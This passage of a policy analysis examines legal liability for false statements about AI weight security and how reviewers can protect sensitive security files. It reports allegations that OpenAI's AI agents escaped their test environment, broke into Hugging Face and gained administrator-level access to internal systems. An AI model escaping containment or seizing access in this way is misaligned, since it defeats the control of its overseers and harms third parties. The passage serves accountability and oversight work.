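But the three cases are weaker precedents than the sums suggest, because no court ruled on whether the statements were false or material. Enforcement is also rare. Tens of thousands of companies do defence work, but according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025), MORSECORP's settlement was only the ninth under an initiative the Justice Department announced in 2021. Enforcement is slow as well, and a six-month training run would have finished long before either Berich, who waited 26 months, or the Georgia Tech officials, who waited more than three years, got a settlement.

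An AI developer that sells to the government faces this kind of liability only for statements connected to the sale. If an agency pays for a chat service and the contract doesn't mention the next model's weights, a lie about those weights may not be material to the payment. The agency can fix this by making the security of those weights a condition of the contract.

Suppose it does, the contract is worth $100 million, and the developer lies. If the court decides that the agency would have paid nothing if it had known, the developer owes $300 million. If the court decides that the weak security only made the service worth 10% less, the developer owes $30 million. A whistleblower would get between $4.5 million and $9 million of the $30 million.

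### SolarWinds and Anthropic's investors

The SEC's best-known attempt to punish false statements about security mostly failed. Hackers working for Russia had put malicious code into SolarWinds's software, and the company sent it to thousands of customers before anyone noticed in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud.

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He found that the company's filings had warned investors about cyberattacks starkly enough, and that its press releases and blog posts were too general to count as fraud. He also rejected the SEC's theory that the rules on accounting controls cover cybersecurity, and its claims about what the company told investors after the attack.

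The judge let only one part of the SEC's case proceed, against both SolarWinds and Brown. It concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website that described its access controls and password rules. The SEC alleged that people inside the company knew the description was wrong. The SEC dropped the claim in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

The ruling exposes companies to liability for specific claims but not for broad warnings. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, gave investors a fairly specific warning about job applicants with false identities. Warnings like this make it harder for investors to argue later that a company hid the risk. Anthropic was also right to disclose that people had already tried this, since describing a past event as a mere possibility can mislead investors.

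The listing increases Anthropic's legal risk from false statements in the offering documents. Investors who bought shares in the offering need to prove only that the documents contained a material falsehood or left out something needed to make them accurate. They don't have to prove that Anthropic meant to mislead them. A law that shields many corporate forecasts from investors' lawsuits doesn't cover forecasts made in a company's first public offering.

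A reviewer can compare what the company told investors in its offering documents with what it says in the review. If Anthropic told investors that it might be unable to stop state hackers but told the reviewer that they were very unlikely to steal the weights, the reviewer should ask which statement its security team believes. Investors' lawsuits are a poor substitute for the review because damages depend on how much money shareholders lost, and a stolen model could do great harm to other people even if the share price recovers within a week.

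### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the closest US law has to a rule on statements about weight security. Developers that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year must publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Checkpoints are unreleased weights, so the framework should cover them.

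The law requires a developer to follow its own framework but doesn't set a minimum level of security. Developers of frontier models must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large ones must also not misstate whether they comply with their frameworks. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, notes that a developer must publish material changes to its framework within 30 days. A developer could therefore relax a rule in the second month of a training run and not disclose the change until the third month.

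Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. An earlier version of the bill was tougher. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the exemption for good faith and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Dropping the audits matters most here, because an auditor might have caught a false statement that the attorney general has no reason to suspect.

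The duty to report incidents is narrow too. In *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, KQED explains that developers must report a critical safety incident to the state only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights and only studies them, the developer may not have to report the theft to the state.

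New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in March 2026, it uses the same revenue threshold as SB 53 for large developers and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original figures were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Act forbids false or misleading statements (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026) and gives oversight powers to the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office that runs the scheme and pay towards its costs (BillTrack50). An office with its own budget and filings to compare could notice contradictions that a busy attorney general would miss.

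The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with High cyber abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

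### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. The suit alleges misstatement and inadequate safeguards. The front page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53.

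Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He says it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped from their test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, which he says makes the company a public nuisance regardless of what it promised. He wants a court order to change its practices, civil penalties, and any profits from the conduct, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports.

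The suit isn't about stolen weights, but it includes a similar allegation, that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. More importantly for a review before training, Bonta is suing over how a company described and secured its internal work on unreleased models. If the nuisance claim succeeds, a developer won't be able to avoid liability by saying little about its security. But Bonta can point to an actual attack, and it would be much harder to persuade a court that a badly guarded checkpoint is a public nuisance before anyone has stolen it.

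The complaint also shows how hard it can be to obtain the facts. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta alleges that the company refused to detail all of them and answered his subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

Other states have also acted. Alabama issued a subpoena over the same attack in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it had released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). Neither case is about protecting model weights.

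California's case against the genetic testing company 23andMe also uses the unfair competition law and is a simpler example of misstatement. Bloomberg Law's *California Sues 23andMe Over 2023 Breach of Millions’ DNA Data* reports the state's allegation that the company kept assuring customers it had had no security incident, even as it negotiated with the hacker and paid a ransom. If the allegation is true, the company's own payment records contradict its assurances.

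### Promises and facts

Before a training run, much of what a developer says about its security is about the future. Suppose it tells a reviewer in January that two people will have to approve every copy of the weights by 1 March, when the run starts. On 1 March the approval system isn't ready, and the developer blames a late delivery. The statement has turned out wrong, but to prove fraud someone would have to show that the developer never meant to keep its promise, or that the promise was misleading because of facts the developer left out. A January email in which an engineer told her manager that the system would take until June would be good evidence. Without such evidence, the developer's excuse would be hard to disprove.

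SB 53 partly avoids the problem of proving intent because it obliges large developers to follow their frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework to require two-person approval from the first day of training, the state doesn't have to show what the developer intended when it made the promise. But developers write their own frameworks and can leave out the start date.

A reviewer can replace much of the promise with statements about the present. The developer could certify that on 15 January it had ordered the hardware, that the supplier had confirmed delivery by 10 February, and that four named engineers were working on the software. Each statement would be true or false on the day the developer signed it. On the morning of 1 March, the developer would sign a second certificate about what is running.

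Dated certificates quickly become inaccurate, because an administrator can add 50 accounts the next day. The agreement should therefore also require the developer to update them within a set number of days. "Promptly" is too loose, since a delay like MORSECORP's would outlast the whole run. Five working days seems reasonable for most changes, and one day for a new copy of the weights. A duty to update also gives the developer a reason not to look for problems, so the agreement should require checks on fixed dates.

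If a named person has to sign the security claims, that person has to ask questions first. MORSECORP's head of security thought the company's claims were false. If the company had needed his signature on the score, it would have had to deal with his objections or find someone else to sign. However, a security chief may take the blame for the chief executive's decisions. Brown faced the case against him for two years, and some good candidates will turn down a job with that risk. It would be fairer if the chief executive signed too, and if both could rely on written confirmations from the engineers who run the systems.

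Of the three, the dated certificate has to come first, because without it there is nothing to update and little worth signing. The duty to update matters most during the run, because the checkpoints become more valuable every week.

### Whether liability makes developers say less

The usual objection to penalties for false statements is that companies will make only statements too vague to disprove. SolarWinds escaped liability for its general statements but had to defend its specific ones, and OpenAI could defend its release of GPT-5.3-Codex partly because its framework was ambiguous. A lawyer who knew of both examples would likely advise a developer to write "appropriate access controls" and omit the number of accounts with access.

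Commenters on the online forum article *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* debated this. One pointed out that developers already have reasons to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Another accepted that penalties could add to those reasons, but thought they would still do more good than harm if the law also requires developers to make sufficiently detailed statements.

That condition seems right, and a reviewer can meet it more easily than the public can. A reviewer who decides whether a training run may start can withhold approval until the form contains a number, while a developer can answer a member of the public with a slogan. Much of the vagueness in public statements may remain, which is tolerable if a specific, signed version exists.

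The argument also depends on deterrence, and the state penalties look far too small to provide it. Suppose a developer would have to delay a run by two months, at a cost of $60 million, to fix its storage, and would have a 20% chance of being caught if it lied instead. Lying would be less expensive on average unless the penalty exceeded $300 million. SB 53's maximum for one violation is $1 million. Triple damages on the whole of a $100 million contract would just reach the threshold. Executives also worry about their reputations and their own legal bills, so the real deterrent is stronger than this calculation implies, but probably not by enough to close a 300-fold gap.

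Raising the chance of detection would help as much as raising the penalty, and detection depends mostly on insiders. Under the False Claims Act, an engineer who knows about the 400 accounts could receive millions of dollars for reporting them. Under SB 53 she can sue if the company retaliates, but according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), she can obtain only court orders and her lawyers' fees. An engineer at a company that rents out the data centre may not even be able to sue, because the legislature removed contractors from the bill. A reviewer can give both engineers a confidential way to report a false certificate while the run can still be stopped.

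## Protecting the security information given to reviewers

Much of the information a reviewer needs would also help a thief. A signed certificate naming the 43 people who can read a checkpoint is good evidence because it would be easy to disprove if it were false, but a thief could use it to choose whom to bribe. A diagram of every place where the training software saves a checkpoint would help a reviewer or a thief find a forgotten copy.

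*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that letting outsiders learn even the general design of a company's security creates security risks, and that people who review several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. A developer could use these risks as an excuse to show a reviewer almost nothing, so the two sides need to agree on how the reviewer can see the evidence safely.

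### What a thief could use

| Contents of the file | What a thief could learn | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of policies, such as "two people approve every copy" | Little that a competent thief wouldn't assume | Hardly matters |
| Reports on faults the developer has fixed | Which mistakes the company tends to make | Perhaps months |
| Network plans and the locations of checkpoints | Which systems to attack, and in what order | Until the developer rebuilds them |
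| Faults nobody has fixed yet | A way in | Until the repair |
| Names and vetting files of staff with access | Whom to bribe or threaten, and how | Often for years |

The staff list is dangerous because a spy could use it to approach fewer people, with less risk of being reported. Suppose 20 of a developer's 2,000 employees can copy the weights. A spy who approached employees at random would need about 95 attempts on average to reach one of the 20. If each person approached has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that 95 attempts go unreported is less than 1%. With the list, the spy could approach one of the 20 first, with only a 5% chance of being reported. Real spies can narrow the search with job titles on social media, so the list would help them less than this, but probably still a lot.

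Security engineers commonly object to this kind of secrecy on the grounds that a system should stay safe even if an attacker knows everything about it except the keys. That is a good reason to publish policies and to distrust a developer who says its design would fail if anyone saw it. The argument doesn't apply to faults that haven't been fixed. It also doesn't apply to the personal vulnerabilities of staff, such as an engineer's gambling debts, because a developer can't remove them by redesigning its system.

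### What US law protects

If the reviewer is a federal agency, anyone can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The most relevant exemption, Exemption 4, lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in 2019. The case began when a newspaper, the Argus Leader, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food-stamp payments. Since 1974, courts had generally asked whether releasing information that companies were required to submit would cause "substantial competitive harm" or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Court rejected that test. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private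 and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

A developer's network plans should easily meet the test for confidentiality. The Supreme Court didn't decide whether the government must have promised to keep the information private, but CM Trade Law's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* reports that several courts have since held that no promise is needed. A developer should still get one in writing, because the Justice Department says that information loses its protection if the agency had told companies it would publish the information.

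Another gap comes from a 2016 law that lets agencies withhold information only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the Second Circuit held that the interests Exemption 4 protects are the submitter's commercial or financial ones. An agency could therefore withhold a network plan because a theft would cause the developer large financial losses. It would have more trouble using this exemption to withhold information whose release would endanger the public without harming the company commercially.

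Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) status gives stronger protection. If a company voluntarily gives qualifying information to the Department of Homeland Security, the government shields it from disclosure under FOIA and similar state laws, and from use in civil lawsuits and regulation, according to the *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions* from the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. An official who wilfully discloses the information without permission can lose their job and spend up to a year in prison, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Title 6, §673*.

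But PCII suits a review that has no power to block a training run. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, a submission is voluntary only if the agency didn't use legal power to compel it. Another clause, reprinted in OpenJurist's *Part B*, excludes information that a company submits, or an agency relies on, for a licensing or permitting decision. If a training run needed a permit, PCII would not cover the security information submitted with the application. It is also unclear whether a training cluster counts as critical infrastructure, because the law defines the term by the damage that loss or destruction of the infrastructure would cause, and stealing a model leaves the owner's copy intact.

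The bar on lawsuits could also make it harder to hold a developer liable for false statements. It covers only information submitted in good faith, so it shouldn't protect a deliberate lie, but the developer's lawyers could argue that a false statement was made in good faith.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyber threats with each other or the government. It exempts what they share from federal and state disclosure laws and limits their liability. The law is mainly for warnings, such as the address of a malicious website or a new hacking technique, so most of a security file wouldn't qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the law doesn't specifically address AI.

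Companies also can't count on the Act staying in force throughout a six-month training run. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) lists limits on FOIA disclosure and regulatory use among the protections that expired with it. The Act has since alternated between short renewals and lapses. A stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). As of November, the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the law for ten years, but the Senate version wouldn't (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026).

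### California and the European Union

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it has to publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Developers also send the state reports about safety incidents and about risks from using their own models internally, and the law exempts these reports from public records requests. State officials may still pass them to other parts of government, which creates more copies, although they must first strongly consider the risks.

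Article 78 of the EU AI Act also limits authorities to requesting data that is strictly necessary, and requires them to protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. These are the right duties, but the article doesn't define "adequate", so an authority might keep the plans of a weight store built to SL4 on an ordinary office network and believe it had complied.

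### Secrecy rules for nuclear plants, chemical plants and laboratories

Congress has passed laws to keep security information confidential when some industries are required to give it to the government. An AI law that made security reviews compulsory would need similar protections, since the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) program wouldn't cover the information developers had to submit.

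The nuclear rules are the most complete. They create a category called Safeguards Information for detailed security plans that aren't classified but could help someone attack a plant. The rules apply to everyone who holds the information, including the plant's own contractors. To see it, a person needs a work-related reason and, with some exceptions, must undergo an FBI fingerprint check and be found trustworthy. Unattended papers must be kept in a locked security container.

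Chemical plants had a comparable category, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information, which people could see only if they needed it and had completed training. The select agent law is narrower and mainly stops federal agencies from publicly releasing registration records and the security details of particular laboratories.

The nuclear model fits AI best because a private auditor, a cloud company and a government agency might all hold parts of the same file, and if a rule covered only the agency, the other two would be bound only by their contracts. But a secrecy law doesn't stop people who are willing to break it, and hackers got into the chemical regulator's system even though it had such a law.

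### The break-in at the chemical regulator

CISA ran the federal programme that protected chemical plants from terrorists. Plants sent their security information to an online system called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. From 23 to 26 January 2024, an intruder had access to part of it.

In a letter to the companies, CISA (2024) listed what might have been exposed:

- surveys that described each site's layout, the dangerous chemicals it held and how it stored them
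- assessments of the site's weaknesses, such as missing training or too few resources
- security plans, with existing and future protections
- details of people whom the government had checked for terrorist ties, including names, dates of birth and sometimes passport numbers
- the names and business contact details of the system's users

Together, these could tell a terrorist which plant to attack, how to get in and who worked there.

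The intruder got in through an Ivanti device that connected the system to the outside, then installed a webshell, a program for sending commands to a machine over the web. The intruder used it several times over two days. CISA noticed suspicious activity on 26 January, took the system offline and began an investigation. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* says its publisher first reported the incident in March. CISA's letter to the companies is dated 20 June, almost five months after the intrusion.

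The agency found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data or got beyond the Ivanti device, but it warned everyone as a precaution. The agency had encrypted all the information in the system and kept the keys where the intruder's kind of access couldn't reach them. Outsiders can't check the agency's finding, and a lack of evidence of theft doesn't prove that none took place, but the encryption makes it plausible that no data was taken. A reviewer of AI developers should likewise store files and keys separately.

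The programme had expired in July 2023, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA Warns Chemical Facilities of Data Theft*. Six months later, its system still held information that companies had submitted since 2007. CISA may have kept it in case Congress revived the programme, since the plants would otherwise have had to start again. But the plants bore the risk of a break-in during months when the government wasn't using their plans to regulate them.

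Holding less information also kept CISA from directly warning the people it had checked, because it had no authority to collect their contact details. It had to ask the companies to pass on the warning or send it the addresses, and they could refuse. A reviewer of an AI developer could also leave staff contact details with the developer, provided the developer agrees in advance to notify its staff within a fixed time.

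In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which held the files from US government background checks, disclosed that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people, including many of the long questionnaires that applicants for security clearances fill in. The hackers also took about 5.6 million sets of fingerprints, which nobody can change. A central file on everyone who can access the weights of the leading AI models would be far smaller, but a foreign intelligence service might want it just as much.

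### Seeing less and keeping less

Reviewers can most reliably avoid losing a developer's files by never taking possession of them. They can do most of the checks in a security review on the developer's premises and take away only the results.

| Method | What it prevents | What it costs the review |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection on site | Copies outside the developer's control | Travel time, and the developer can prepare for the visit |
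| Read-only room | Copying of documents that take days to study | Reviewers can't use their own tools or easily consult a colleague |
| Cleared reviewers | Access by people with known warning signs | A smaller choice of experts |
| Short retention | A growing archive of old secrets | It is harder to compare one year with the next |
| Findings without details | Leaks through the report itself | Readers have to trust the reviewer |

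The methods work best in combination. A developer could put its network plans on a computer with no outside connection, in a room where reviewers can't bring phones. Charnock and colleagues mention such document rooms, along with escorts, screening and accounts that deactivate automatically, and say other industries use these routinely. The developer might want to check the reviewers' notes before they leave. It should be able to remove only details on a list that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as network addresses. Otherwise, it could remove criticism too.

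Reviewers who leave without copies have trouble proving later what they saw, for example if the developer replaces a damaging page. A digital fingerprint solves much of this problem. Before leaving, the reviewer runs the complete file through a standard formula that turns it into 64 characters, and keeps those characters. Changing one letter of the file would produce a different result, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the characters. The developer keeps the sealed file, and a court or second reviewer can later confirm that it is the same one. The agreement has to forbid the developer from destroying the file.

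A clearance mainly lets a reviewer see the government's intelligence about who is trying to steal the weights. It doesn't make the file any safer, because a cleared reviewer's laptop is as easy to hack as anyone else's. Many of the victims in the 2015 theft had government clearances.

Limiting how many organisations hold the file of security information, and for how long, can greatly reduce the risk of theft. Suppose each organisation holding the file has an independent 3% chance each year of losing it to a hacker. The chance of at least one theft is about 46% if four organisations keep the file for five years, but less than 1% if one organisation keeps it for three months.

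A limit on outgoing data does little to protect a reviewer's files, because they are much smaller than the weights. Even at three kilobytes a second, an attacker could steal a five-megabyte report in less than half an hour. Any files the reviewer keeps therefore need other protections, such as encryption and access for very few people.

### Borrowing from RUSI's framework

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, is the most detailed public guide to giving outsiders access. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and was funded by Google. It gives what it calls indicative ratings of seven types of access against a set of risks. For access to computing infrastructure, it rates stolen login details and access that stays open after the work ends as high risks,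 and theft of the model as a medium one.

They also list controls, most of which would suit a security review. Evaluators' accounts expire automatically, evaluators see only what they need, and contracts require them to destroy the data afterwards. Evaluators may also have to pass an assessment of their own security before they get access. Given what happened at CISA, a security reviewer should have to pass one too, and the developer could reasonably ask the reviewer for the same quality of evidence that the developer has to provide.

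Hurel and colleagues wrote for outside organisations that test what models do, and they exclude government regulators. An evaluator's access is dangerous mainly because it provides a route to the model, whereas a security reviewer might know how to steal the model without ever having access to it. Hurel and colleagues' ratings have no category for a list of unfixed security flaws or a file on an engineer's debts.

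Some of the controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend would need changes. They suggest limiting access to the agreed task, which makes sense for someone running a fixed set of tests. But a security reviewer is looking for copies the developer forgot to mention, and a scope set by the developer could leave those out. They also recommend logging and reviewing each session. If the developer can read the log during the review, it will learn what the reviewer suspects and can fix or hide problems before the next visit. An independent person could hold the log until the review ends, with automatic alarms for anything that looks like theft.

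### Who checks the reviewer

Secrecy hides a reviewer's mistakes as well as a developer's weaknesses. A reviewer who approved a training run after talking with the developer for two hours could publish the same one-word verdict as one who spent two months looking for stray checkpoints.

Someone other than the reviewer therefore has to be able to see the evidence. If the reviewer is a federal agency, its inspector general or the GAO could do this. The GAO examined the select agent programme and published its criticisms without revealing any laboratory's defences. If the reviewer is a private auditor, a second auditor could repeat one review in ten, using the sealed files. The confidentiality agreement must also let reviewers and the developer's staff report suspected crimes to the authorities.

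A reviewer could publish quite a lot without helping a thief, including the date and scope of the review, the security level it tested for, the decision, the number of findings at each level of severity, and how many remain unresolved after their deadline. The published version would leave out the names of systems, details of the faults and the people involved. The US nuclear regulator does something comparable in its annual report to Congress on mock attacks against power plants, which has a classified version and a public one.

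Thieves can learn something even from a bare rating. If a reviewer announces that one developer is at SL2 and its rivals are at SL3, thieves will know which developer to target first. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a reviewer could delay publishing a bad rating in the same way. The delay does little harm if the reviewer can stop the run in the meantime. If the reviewer can't, public embarrassment may be the only pressure on the developer, and a 90-day delay would postpone it for half of a six-month run.

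Redaction is the easiest of these protections to abuse. Suppose a reviewer makes ten findings, six of them serious. A developer allowed to remove anything "related to security" could delete those six and publish only the four minor ones. Every sentence in the published report would be true, but the report would mislead readers about the developer's security. The 2026 agreements with outside evaluators already give AI companies some rights to redact.

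A better rule would let the developer remove the details of a finding but never its existence or severity. The developer would have to explain how the removed details could help an attacker, and embarrassment wouldn't be a good enough reason. The reviewer would decide, and an independent person with access to the sealed file could settle disputes within, say, ten working days. Redactions should also expire, because the description of a fault can usually go back into the report once the developer has repaired it. If the developer still objects a year later, the reviewer should check whether the developer has made the repair.
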